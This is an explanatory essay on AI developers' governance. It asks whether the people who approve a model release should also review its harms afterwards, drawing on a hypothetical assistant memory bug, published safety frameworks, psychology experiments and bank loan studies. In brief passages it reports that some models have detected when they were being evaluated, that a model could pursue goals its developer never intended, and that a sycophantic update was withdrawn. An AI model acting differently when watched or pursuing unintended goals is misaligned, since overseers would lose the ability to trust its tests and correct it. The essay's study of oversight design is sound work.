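# Separating deployment approval from post-deployment safety review inside AI developers

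## Approving a release and reviewing it afterwards

A company that develops AI systems makes safety decisions both before and after it releases a system. In deployment approval, somebody decides before release whether the system may go out to users, or to more users than before, and on what conditions. If evidence of harm emerges after release, somebody has to judge whether it calls for a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal, a process called post-deployment safety review.

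The people who approve a release can also review it afterwards. They know the system well and nobody has to brief them, but they would be judging the results of their own decision. Some banks, drug regulators and makers of safety-critical software give the later review to someone else. Whether an AI developer would catch harms better by doing the same depends on details that the phrase "independent review" tends to leave unclear, such as whom the reviewers are independent of and what they can order.

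### One update, from final tests to rollback

Imagine a company whose chat assistant handles ten million conversations a day. Its training team has built an update that lets the assistant remember more from a user's earlier conversations.

The training team and a group of testers run the final tests on the imagined update, which passes them all. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first ran automated tests and had experienced staff spend hours using the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". Some safety tests could block a launch. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at how they rated and used it. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and had people deliberately attack the model.

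The results go to the approving unit, the people who decide on release or are accountable for that decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), when a model could cause severe harm, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. In the imagined company, the head of product signs off on the release.

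When the head of product approves a release, she should also record her reasons and what would change her decision. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer records why it considers a model's large-scale risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it reached the decision. Developers can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) similarly commits the company to recording its justification and the conditions that would undo it. Such limits, assumptions and triggers are release conditions, and they are just as useful for harms too small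 for the Code. The head of product writes that testers never saw the assistant confuse one person's details with another's, and that one confirmed case involving health would reopen her decision.

Operations engineers then release the update in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a "canary" release, in which a few users get the new version first and the share grows while software checks preset criteria. If a warning measure spikes, the software reverses the release. The imagined update reaches 1% of users on Monday and all of them by Friday, and no warning measure spikes.

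From this point, a monitoring team watches for signs of harm. OpenAI's framework lists possible sources of information about problems, including automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press. Twelve days after full release, a support agent forwards a complaint. A father had asked how much fever medicine to give his daughter, and the assistant calculated the dose using his weight, which it had stored from a conversation about dieting. The complaint is a signal, meaning information that suggests a harm that is new or more frequent than the company accepted at approval. A monitoring analyst spends three days reproducing the error and searching for others like it. She finds eleven and passes on the file.

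Who opens the file depends on the company's structure. It may go to the head of product, who then reviews her own approval, or to a separate reviewing unit whose members took no part in the approval. The reviewer can ask the training team for a fix, such as an instruction never to use remembered body weights in medical answers, or restrict the system by switching memory off in health conversations. The reviewer can also order or recommend a rollback, which withdraws the update and restores the earlier version, or leave the system unchanged and record why. Engineers carry out the decision. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends preparing runbooks, which are guides that set out in advance who owns the problem, how to assess it and how to back out of the change, along with a log that links each response to the signal that prompted it.

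### Why testing before release cannot find every harm

More testing of the same kind would probably not have saved the father. Suppose the assistant makes this mistake in one conversation out of 50,000. A tester who runs 10,000 independent conversations has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.82. With ten million real conversations a day, the mistake would happen about 200 times a day. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At this company's scale, 10,000 tests without a failure would therefore give 95% confidence only that there are fewer than about 3,000 failures a day.

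Even that calculation makes the tests look better than they are, because it assumes that they resemble real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers mostly test in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

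People also find new uses for a system after release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) says that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to another tool, such as a web browser, and that nobody can reliably foresee how two AI systems will interact.

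Other harms appear too slowly for a short trial to catch. If a chatbot gradually makes some users more dependent on it, a two-week trial will end before there is much to measure. Rao and colleagues report that this kind of tracking needs extra logging and longer observation, and that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late or never.

The system itself changes when a developer trains it further or builds it into a new product. OpenAI's framework names both as possible reasons to reassess a model. It also commits the company to treating a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may later reveal more of them.

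A model can also be dangerous before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that staff could misuse a powerful model, thieves could steal it, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's push for stronger safeguards during training to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early signs that its then-unreleased Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, may therefore need its own approval and later review.

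### Monitoring and review

Monitoring means collecting and sifting reports, logs and tests after release. It provides evidence for the review but does not involve making decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information to draw on: who has built the model into which applications, how people use those applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Assessment begins when someone compares those outcomes with the pre-release risk analysis, which requires a written record of the release conditions.

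The Code of Practice covers gathering information after release and acting on it in separate measures. Under one measure, developers gather information through channels such as user feedback, anonymous reporting and bug bounties. Under others, they determine whether the risk is still acceptable and, if it is not, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. These measures assign both duties to the developer as a whole.

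A developer can be good at approving releases and have almost nothing in place for reviewing them afterwards. One participant in NIST's workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Published policies do not always help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI company Cohere has a plan for identifying, tracking and resolving incidents but gives no operational details. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, found commitments on the timing of evaluations in nine of them, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Testing a model again after release does not fill the gap, because a schedule of tests does not settle who judges the results.

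Automatic rollback triggers are release conditions that software enforces, because somebody chose the thresholds before release. They can look like review because they act afterwards. They work only for harms that somebody thought to measure, and the imagined company had no alarm for a child's dose calculated from the father's weight.

### A ladder of separation

"Separate" can mean anything from a colleague at the next desk to another organisation. It helps to picture a ladder:

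1. A different person judges the evidence, though perhaps in the same team as the approver.
2. A different team does it, so the reviewer no longer shares the approver's daily work and targets.
3. The reviewing team has a different reporting line. The manager who answers for the release does not set the reviewers' pay or promotion.
4. The reviewers have their own budget and their own access to data, and need not ask the approving unit for staff, logs or a copy of the model.
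5. The reviewers have binding authority, the right to order a restriction or a rollback. Below this rung they have advisory authority: they analyse and recommend, and another unit decides.
6. A separate organisation does the reviewing.

Engineers have used ladders like this for decades. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted one for mining equipment from an international standard. They recommended an independent person as assessor where a failure would cause only minor injury. Where a failure could threaten life, they advised against relying on one person and called for an independent department or a third party, which could be a division of the same company if it had separate management and resources. According to a summary by the automotive site 42how, the levels of independence in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, rise from a different person,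 to a different team with a different direct supervisor, to a department independent in management, resources and release authority.

These standards separate the checker from the people who build the product. An AI developer also has to ask whether the post-deployment reviewer is independent of the people who approved the release. A safety team that approved the release but wrote none of the training code is independent of the builders, but it would be reviewing its own decision if it also did the post-deployment review.

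A review unit can be independent in one respect but not another. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence, and found that a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial but not financial independence. The office reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle program, but that program funded part of its checks. Authority also need not increase with distance from the team under review. An engineer on night duty may have the power to roll back an update that their own team launched. The Code gives outside evaluators model access and protection from retaliation when they publish, but no power under that measure to order anything. The US drug regulator's safety office could likewise only advise when the painkiller Vioxx came under suspicion.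 A designer should therefore assess a unit's authority and each kind of independence separately, and distrust any single label for the whole.

### What "catching harms better" can mean

For a defect like the mixed-up dose, total harm is roughly

harm per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to carry out the decision).

In the imagined case, the complaint arrived after twelve days and took three more to check. At 200 wrong doses a day, that is 3,000 wrong doses. If the decision then takes five days and the rollback one, another 1,200 follow. A reviewer who decided immediately would have prevented 1,000 of the 4,200, a worthwhile reduction, but most of the damage occurred before any reviewer saw the file. Separating approval from review mainly shortens the time to decide. It shortens detection only if the reviewing unit also helps decide what the company monitors.

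Acting faster on monitoring signals means acting on more false alarms. Suppose monitoring raises 100 signals a month and five are real. A unit that restricts the system every time will miss none of the real problems, but it will needlessly take something useful away from users 95 times. Earlier detection, faster action and fewer false alarms are therefore partial measures, and improving one can worsen another. A developer wants less total harm, counting the harm of needless withdrawals, but that is the hardest to observe.

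Withdrawals are much easier to count, but the count is ambiguous. Two developers might each release 100 updates in a year and withdraw four. One may have approved only four harmful updates and caught them all, while the other approved twenty and still has sixteen in use. Similarly, a developer with no withdrawals may have excellent approval or no working review. The National Research Council wrote that the number of faults found by software checks is an important indicator of success but not the only measure. The US Air Force had told its committee that the mere presence of a capable independent team gave developers a reason to do better work. If review has that effect on approvers, a good reviewing unit will have less to withdraw.

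### Why reorganisations after scandals are hard to learn from

Organisations that separated approval from review after a failure would be the obvious source of evidence, but they seldom change only one thing. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it announced six process changes at once, including new grounds for blocking a launch and fuller release notes. If results improve after several changes like these, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

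Comparing incidents before and after a scandal can also mislead. A scandal tends to follow an unusually bad period, which tends to give way to a more ordinary one whatever managers do. Publicity also changes what gets reported. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the count of incidents may rise after a scandal because people are looking harder, or fall once reporters move on, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

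The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Organisations where one unit approved and reviewed for years without a disaster attract no public inquiry and have little reason to reorganise, so a collection of scandals will contain too many failures of the combined arrangement and will not show how often it works. Better evidence comes from places where the reviewer changed for reasons unrelated to performance, such as routine staff rotation, and where someone recorded what happened to comparable cases that stayed with the original decision-maker.

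## Why approvers may misjudge harm, and what separation costs

Suppose the file on the eleven wrong doses goes to the head of product, who approved the memory update. She is now doing self-review, judging the results of her own decision. She might sincerely conclude that the parents had phrased their questions badly. She might see what went wrong but withhold the file until her promotion comes through. Or she might judge the training team leniently because its manager has promised her a job on his next project.

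The update stays in use in each case, but the causes differ: motivated judgement, deliberate silence to protect a career, and capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the people she oversees. These causes need different remedies. A guarantee that bad news won't hurt an approver's career might end the silence, but it wouldn't change the judgement of an approver who honestly sees no problem.

### Motivated judgement

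Escalation of commitment is the tendency to stand by a failing course of action because one chose it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 students make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. After seeing five years of results, all the students divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Commitment to the first choice was strongest among those who had made it themselves and seen it go badly.

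Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. After bad results, participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it $8.4 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $7.0 million. After good results, they gave it $11.5 million and $9.0 million respectively. People favoured their own choice, but failure did not strengthen that preference, and both groups gave the division less after bad results than after good ones. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed attempt, 365 participants simply put more money into the more promising projects. A developer should probably expect approvers to favour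 their earlier decisions modestly but still respond to failure.

People's bias toward their own earlier decisions seems to come more from how they weigh evidence than from which evidence they look at. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) gave 164 people bad news about an investment and let them pick four of eight expert reports to read. Half the reports favoured investing more. People who had made the original investment chose as even a mix as everyone else, but they judged the reports more favourable to their own choice than a neutral group had. They then reinvested €11.5 million of a possible €20 million, against €8.7 million for the others, and the skewed ratings accounted for part of the gap. The head of product might likewise read every relevant log and still find the reassuring parts more convincing, so requiring her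 to consider all the evidence wouldn't fix the problem.

Giving the review to a colleague may not remove the bias if the colleague wanted the release. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who preferred an option but had not chosen it persisted with it about as long as people who had. In their data, responsibility for the choice had no effect beyond that of preference. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), which reports experiments with a poker-like game played for real money, did find an additional effect of responsibility. On either account, someone who argued for the update at the launch meeting is a poor choice of reviewer, even if she did not sign the approval. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, though its main subject is how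 commitment can pass from one person to another.

A company might prefer to keep the head of product as reviewer and hold her accountable for how she reaches her decision. Earlier research suggested that this kind of accountability reduces escalation, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication that closely followed the original materials and procedure. Letting her change her mind quietly may not help much either, since Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) found in *Staying the course* that people were as likely to escalate in private as in public.

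These were mostly small decisions about money, made by students or online volunteers. An approver at an AI developer has more at stake, knows the system far better, and judges harm to other people. These differences could make her bias stronger or weaker than theirs.

### Silence and capture

Economists who study auditing have a useful way of telling a failure to see from a failure to speak. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Applied to harms after release, that gives

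share of harms that surface = share noticed × share of those reported.

Motivated judgement reduces the share of harms that approvers notice, because they don't recognise some harms as harms, and deliberate silence reduces the share they report. An approver who asks for a rollback is telling her boss that she let something harmful through, and she may lose a bonus for it. She may also lose some standing with her coworkers, since Dorison et al. found that people who stick with their decisions earn more trust. Some of the best field evidence on this kind of silence comes from bank lending.

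A reviewer who took no part in approving a deployment can report harm without admitting a mistake of her own. But if the head of product sets her pay, she has nearly as strong a reason to keep quiet as someone who approved it.

Capture requires cooperation between an overseer and the people she oversees. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that travels up the hierarchy. A captured overseer may therefore stop looking for problems as well as stop reporting them. The head of product has to judge the training team's work, but both sides know she needs that team for her next launch.

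### A model of capture before and after an accident

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show when it helps to have different people inspect a company before and after an accident. The model is about public regulators and deals only with regulatory capture. The numbers below are illustrative.

The company chooses whether to take care, and outsiders can't see its choice. Care costs it 2 (in millions, say) and raises the chance of avoiding an accident from 75% to 95%. The company receives a reward, t, if there is no accident. After an accident it gets nothing, and it has no assets for the state to seize. The reward can be money, or it can stand for a good reputation or gentler regulation later. Without inspections, the company will take care only if raising its chance of the reward by 20 percentage points is worth at least 2, so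 t must be at least 10.

Now add an inspector who visits at random before any accident. Suppose he visits half the time, and 80% of his visits reveal whether the company took care. The rest reveal nothing. He therefore catches a careless company 40% of the time, and it loses its reward. The company will take care if

0.95t − 2 ≥ (1 − 0.4) × 0.75t,

which is true once t reaches 4. The inspections have cut the necessary reward from 10 to 4.

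If an accident happens and the inspector has learned nothing, an investigator may examine the company afterwards, with the same chance of finding out as the inspector had. The company has already lost its reward by then, so the investigator has nothing left to take away. If officials are honest, the later investigation wastes money, and it makes no difference whether inspection and investigation are done by one body or two.

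This changes if officials can be bribed. A company whose inspector has discovered its carelessness expects to lose 0.75 × 4 = 3, so it would pay him up to 3 to stay silent. Part of any secret payment is wasted, and the wasted share grows with the payment because larger sums are harder to hide. If a payment of b wastes b²/20, paying 10 at once wastes 5, while paying 5 twice wastes 2.5, so colluders prefer several small payments to one large one.

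In the model, the company and the inspector agree in advance what bribe he will get in each of three cases: no accident happens, an accident happens but nobody discovers the carelessness, or an accident happens and an investigation uncovers it. An inspector who also investigates accidents can take the same modest bribe in every case. If somebody else investigates, a successful investigation exposes the bribe along with the carelessness, and the inspector loses whatever he gained. The company then has to make the whole bribe payable in the other two cases, so each payment is larger and more of it is wasted.

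The state can block the deal by paying the inspector as much for reporting carelessness as the company could offer him for hiding it. With a single official, a bribe of 3 is worth 3 − 3²/20 = 2.55 to him. With two bodies, and an investigation after every accident, a careless company has a 25% × 80% = 20% chance of being exposed by an investigator. It can offer 3/0.8 = 3.75 in the other 80% of cases, which is worth 0.8 × (3.75 − 3.75²/20) ≈ 2.44 to the inspector, so the state can pay him less to report carelessness.

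Hiriart and colleagues proved that separation does better whenever capture is a threat and both kinds of inspection sometimes take place. In this example, separation saves only about 4% on the inspector's reward, but the saving grows as successful investigations become more likely. In a version with a cost formula like the one above, the later investigation also becomes worth paying for, because it makes the inspector harder to bribe.

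Splitting the work would save nothing if waste rose only in proportion to the payment. The result also requires that the two officials not collude and that the investigator be able to discover the earlier bribe. The basic version also assumes that each official expects the other to stay honest. In a version where the company can bribe the investigator as well, he too needs a reward for honesty, and separation is certain to be better only if the earlier inspections are frequent enough.

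Governments have both separated and merged such functions. Canada's Department of Transport used to license airlines, run airports and investigate air accidents. Worries about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. The US Department of Energy later merged an office that mainly checked compliance with one that mainly investigated accidents, which Hiriart and colleagues thought unwise.

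### What a bribe could be inside a company

Hiriart and colleagues count promises of future jobs, as well as money, as bribes, and they let an official's reward for honesty represent a better chance of promotion. At an AI developer, the training manager might bribe the head of product with credit for a popular feature, two engineers for her next project or praise at her performance review. Small favours look like ordinary cooperation, but a sudden large one would raise questions, so it seems reasonable to assume that favours become disproportionately harder to hide as they grow.

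It is less plausible that the later reviewer would find out about them. Someone investigating wrong medicine doses reads conversation logs, which won't show what the training manager promised. She would have a better chance if she could read the approval record, including who dismissed which test result and why. A company that separates the two jobs but keeps the approval record from reviewers loses most of the benefit described in the model.

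The model also assumes that whoever designs the arrangement wants carelessness exposed. If the chief executive wants to keep the update deployed and both units report to her, she can pressure both.

### What separation costs

The head of product knows which tests were rushed and which engineer had doubts about storing body weights. A new reviewer has to learn this while the harm continues. If the reviewer spent four days learning how the memory system works, 800 of the 1,000 wrong doses that an instant decision could have prevented would still happen.

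Separation can also weaken responsibility for results. An approver who never faces the consequences may approve more readily, and if she doesn't see the harm files, she won't learn which of her judgements were wrong. Separation could also have the opposite effect on responsibility, as the Air Force's experience of independent checking suggests, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. Sending every finding back to the approver, with her name on the original decision, would at least help her learn from her mistakes.

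Separation duplicates some work. A reviewing unit needs engineers who understand the system, and the company could have used them to test it before release. Hiriart and colleagues accept that a separate body has set-up costs, and they expect separation to raise inspection budgets because it makes both kinds of inspection more worthwhile.

Outsiders may also be too cautious. In another experiment, Schultze and colleagues again found that people who had made the original investment decision were more inclined than outsiders to judge expert reports in the investment's favour. But this time the decision-makers' ratings were close to neutral, while the outsiders' were skewed towards pulling out.

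The poker-like game in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* allows a clearer test, because each hand had a correct answer. In one experiment, 49 players repeatedly chose between paying to continue a hand and dropping out. Continuing was the better bet whenever the chance of losing was below two-thirds. Players were more likely to continue if they had placed the first bet themselves than if a computer had placed it, even when they knew that the computer bet optimally. This attachment led to worse decisions with bad cards but better ones with good cards, because players who had inherited a bet gave up too many hands worth playing. If the same holds for AI releases, separate reviewers will leave fewer harmful updates running but also withdraw more useful ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile when medicine doses are involved, but perhaps not for a feature whose worst fault is an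 occasional awkward reply.

Incentives can add to this caution. If managers judge a reviewing unit only on the harms it misses, its members are blamed for every bad update they leave running and get no credit for the good ones. They may not see the benefits either. Suppose the memory feature causes 200 wrong doses a day, but in 500 conversations it also lets the assistant recall a drug allergy the user forgot to mention. A unit that receives only complaints will switch memory off in health conversations, and nobody will complain about the missing reminders. Somebody has to weigh both figures, and the head of product, though biased, is the person most likely to have them.

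Reviewers also don't stay outsiders for long. A reviewer who decides in the first week to leave the update alone will be judging her own decision when new complaints arrive in the third week. Past mistakes may also affect her judgement. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly continuing an earlier project and wrongly abandoning one had different effects on how the managers handled their next project.

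### Knowledge against candour

The auditing formula can be used to weigh insiders' knowledge against outsiders' willingness to report. Suppose approvers notice 80% of harms, because they know the system, but report only half of those. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of harms are reported. If outsiders notice only 60% but report 90% of those, then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% are reported, and the company does better with outsiders.

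The outsiders lose their advantage if they notice fewer than about 44% of harms, since 0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40. That could easily happen to a small team without its own access to logs. Approvers could also overtake the outsiders without any reorganisation if they reported more than 67.5% of the harms they noticed, because they would then surface more than 54% of all harms.

These percentages are invented, and a company would struggle to measure its own because it can't count harms that nobody noticed. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which cautious outsiders may raise more often, and gives a missed typo the same weight as a missed overdose.

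It does suggest that a company should let approvers keep reporting harms when it gives the final judgement to someone else. If both groups report, and each group's chance of surfacing a harm is independent of whether the other surfaces it, about 72% of harms surface (1 − 0.6 × 0.46). If the outsiders find everything the approvers would have reported, the figure stays at 54%. But approvers may report less once they think of finding harms as somebody else's job.

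## Evidence from banks on reporting problems with one's own decisions

It is hard for a company to count the harms its staff noticed but didn't report, though banks can come closer than most. A loan officer recommends lending to a firm, then reports to the bank for months or years on how likely the firm is to repay. The firm eventually repays or defaults, and anyone with access to the files can check whether the officer's reports gave any warning. Some banks also move officers between borrowers on a fixed timetable, so their files show what changes when someone who didn't recommend the loan is about to take over.

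### Loan officers who expect a successor

In the 2008 draft of *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms at a multinational bank in Argentina. The figures below come from that draft. The abstract of the 2010 published version reports the same main findings without numbers.

Each officer both recommended how much the bank should lend to each firm she managed and rated the firm's risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. She had discretion over ratings 1 to 3, but firms already in default had to be rated 4 or 5. Her expected bonus rose with the revenue from her firms, and her contract did not reward accurate ratings.

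The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. When an officer had managed a firm for almost that long, the relationship had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. The timing depended on when she had taken the firm on, not on how the firm was doing, and could differ for each of her firms. Hertzberg and colleagues could also see how other banks rated the same firms, because Argentina's central bank collects those ratings. If a firm was really deteriorating, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too.

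At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, her ratings helped predict default. Firms she rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than firms she rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. This gap had disappeared by the end of the second year, but it returned as rotation approached and reached 28 points around the end of the third year. Officers mostly erred by giving good ratings to firms that were heading for default, and they downgraded these firms in the third year.

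The officers' ratings became less predictive for two years, but they should have improved steadily if the officers had simply been getting to know their firms. The bank also had a computer-generated rating, based on each firm's accounts, collateral and payment history, and its predictive power did not show the same pattern. Officers had to keep collecting the data for that rating, so they were probably withholding bad news rather than neglecting the firms.

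Perhaps the most important check concerns officers who were due to be replaced but stayed. Their ratings also improved in the third year, so the improvement didn't depend on a new person arriving. Officers who had recommended the loans became more candid because they expected someone else to look at those loans.

### What silence was worth to an officer

Hertzberg and colleagues had no salary data, so they used the number of firms an officer managed, and the amount lent to those firms, as a sign of the bank's opinion of her. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year of an assignment went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, while newly assigned officers who downgraded a firm in their first six months suffered no measurable loss.

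If the new officer exposed the problem, her predecessor suffered. The draft's introduction puts this harm at two to four times the harm from reporting the bad news oneself, but a later passage puts it at four to five times. The draft's estimates give ratios from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the control variables and on whether one counts firms or money, so the lower range is safer to quote.

The draft includes a small model of the officer's choice. A bad loan suggests that she is poor at lending, but reporting it suggests that she is good at spotting trouble. In an illustrative example, the bank initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she is skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time, and an unskilled officer's 20%. A skilled officer notices 75% of her bad loans, and an unskilled one 25%. Unlike the full model, this example assumes that a borrower's fortunes don't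 change.

If she reports a bad loan, the bank's estimate that she is skilled falls to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%.

If nobody will ever check, the officer does better by hiding the problem. Every officer in her position would keep quiet, so the bank learns nothing from her silence and its estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose a successor has an even chance of finding it, and the bank expects officers to report whatever they know. If the successor exposes the loan, the bank concludes that the first officer both lent badly and missed the problem, and its estimate falls to

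(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 62%. If she stays silent, the estimate therefore averages 35%, below the 43% she gets by reporting, so she reports.

With these numbers, hiding the problem becomes worthwhile again if the successor's chance of finding it falls below about 29%, so a successor who can't see the relevant files does little to deter hiding.

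The threat of rotation may also leave successors with few problems to find. Officers at the Argentine bank made ten times as many downgrades in the six months before rotation was due as in the six months after. Counting only the problems that new officers discovered would make the rotation policy look almost useless, even though most of its benefit came before they arrived.

However, the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and bad news had no significant effect on their later careers. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that these officers already had established reputations, but caution that older and younger officers may have managed different kinds of firms. If they are right about reputation, the threat of exposure may have little effect on a senior executive whose standing is secure.

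More bad news did not reduce the bank's overall lending. The bank began responding to the ratings once they became informative, and over most of a year before rotation its lending to these firms rose by about 41% relative to other banks' lending. Honest reports about the bad firms apparently made the bank more confident about the good ones.

### New managers and old loans

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years, expecting new managers to be less attached to problem loans than the managers who had made them. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for expected loan losses (provisions) and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that banks were dismissing executives because losses had already come to light. However, executives don't leave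 at random, and a board that is growing worried about the bank might both replace its managers and demand a stricter look at its loans.

Government-owned banks in India avoid much of this difficulty because their chief executives must retire at a fixed age. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) examined 79 such changes of chief executive. In a new chief executive's first quarter, provisions rose by 8.5% relative to income. Lending fell by 7.04% during the transition year.

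Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the new chiefs were managing their personal risk by protecting themselves against loans they knew little about. They also considered two other explanations. New chiefs might exaggerate losses at the start to make their later results look better, but this fits poorly because the extra provisions mostly reflected loans that did go bad later. New chiefs might also be telling the truth about their predecessors' mistakes, but two findings count against this. The fall in lending did not come from ending "evergreened" loans, in which a bank lends a struggling borrower more money to hide that the borrower can't repay. Share prices also fell by 1.7% around the new chief's first results, whereas earlier research had found that investors welcome the truth about bad loans.

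The share-price evidence seems weaker than the rest, because prices can also fall when the truth is worse than investors expected. The new chiefs may have been both more honest and more timid. An increase in reported problems after a change of reviewer doesn't establish that the new reviewer has better judgement.

Unlike the Argentine loan officers, the Indian chiefs didn't change their behaviour in their last year. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to how well an outgoing chief knows the bank. Another possible reason is that a chief about to retire has less of a career to lose if a successor finds a problem.

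### Opposed incentives before a loan

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, reports a much larger effect, but his study is about loan approval. He studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a European bank that required a risk manager to approve the riskier ones, and found that involving the risk manager cut defaults by more than half.

Berg's 2014 draft describes the procedure. A loan officer, whose pay depended on the volume of loans, entered the applicant's details into a computer, which calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The officer could approve safer applications alone but had to send riskier ones to a risk manager in another department. The risk manager received a fixed salary, and the risk manager's department took the blame for excessive defaults. The risk manager read the documents and spoke to the loan officer but never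 to the applicant.

Berg compared loans just above and below the threshold for review by a risk manager, because risk managers handled the harder cases and a comparison of all loans would have been misleading. Until April 2009, an application needed a risk manager only if the loan exceeded the value of the home. Among borrowers with ratings of 3 or 4, 5.26% of those below the threshold defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77% of those above it. The larger loans looked riskier but defaulted less often because a risk manager with a reason to say no had examined them.

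In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to more applications. Defaults dropped among the newly covered loans, but not in the same way among the others. Some officers might have changed an applicant's details to avoid the threshold, so Berg also classified loans by the details first entered, and the effect remained.

Berg's study doesn't test review after approval, because neither the loan officer nor the risk manager monitored the borrower once the bank had made the loan. Berg points out that the conflict in his study comes from the two employees' opposed incentives, while in Argentina it came from officers having to report on their own past decisions. His results support involving someone with different incentives in deployment approval. They also make it more plausible, but don't show, that a later reviewer could judge well from documents alone.

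The default figures also leave out good borrowers whom the risk managers rejected, though the managers were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications and accepted about 80%.

### When nobody can prove who was at fault

Rotation had the opposite effect in a study of farm loans. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2021) examined an Indian government-owned bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The bank made crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no tax. Each loan was due in a single repayment after exactly twelve months, so a loan made late in an officer's posting would fall due under her successor.

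Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues argue that both the officer who made the loan and her successor put in less effort. The first officer knew that a failure would surface after she had left, and her successor knew that she could blame the first officer. The bank couldn't tell which of them was at fault, because the decision to lend had rested on impressions of the farmer that nobody could verify afterwards.

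A handover may also do damage because the new loan officer lacks the old one's relationship with borrowers. *Does Soft Information Matters* (Drexler and Schoar, 2011) found that borrowers in Chile were 15% more likely to miss a payment or fall behind when their loan officer was unexpectedly absent. MIT News reports almost 22% from the published study, for clients who had been in good standing. But lost relationships can't explain two of Bhowal and colleagues' findings in India. Loans did worse even when the officer had been due to leave and then stayed, and it made no difference whether the officer had dealt with the farmer before. Slack lending by an officer who expected to leave can explain the first finding.

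A successor could verify only one thing about these farmers, which was whether they had defaulted on an earlier loan from the bank. Officers near the end of their postings became less likely to lend to farmers with a previous default. The same officers thus became more careful about verifiable information while becoming less careful about the rest. The Argentine bank could compare an officer's ratings with loan documents and regular interest payments, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

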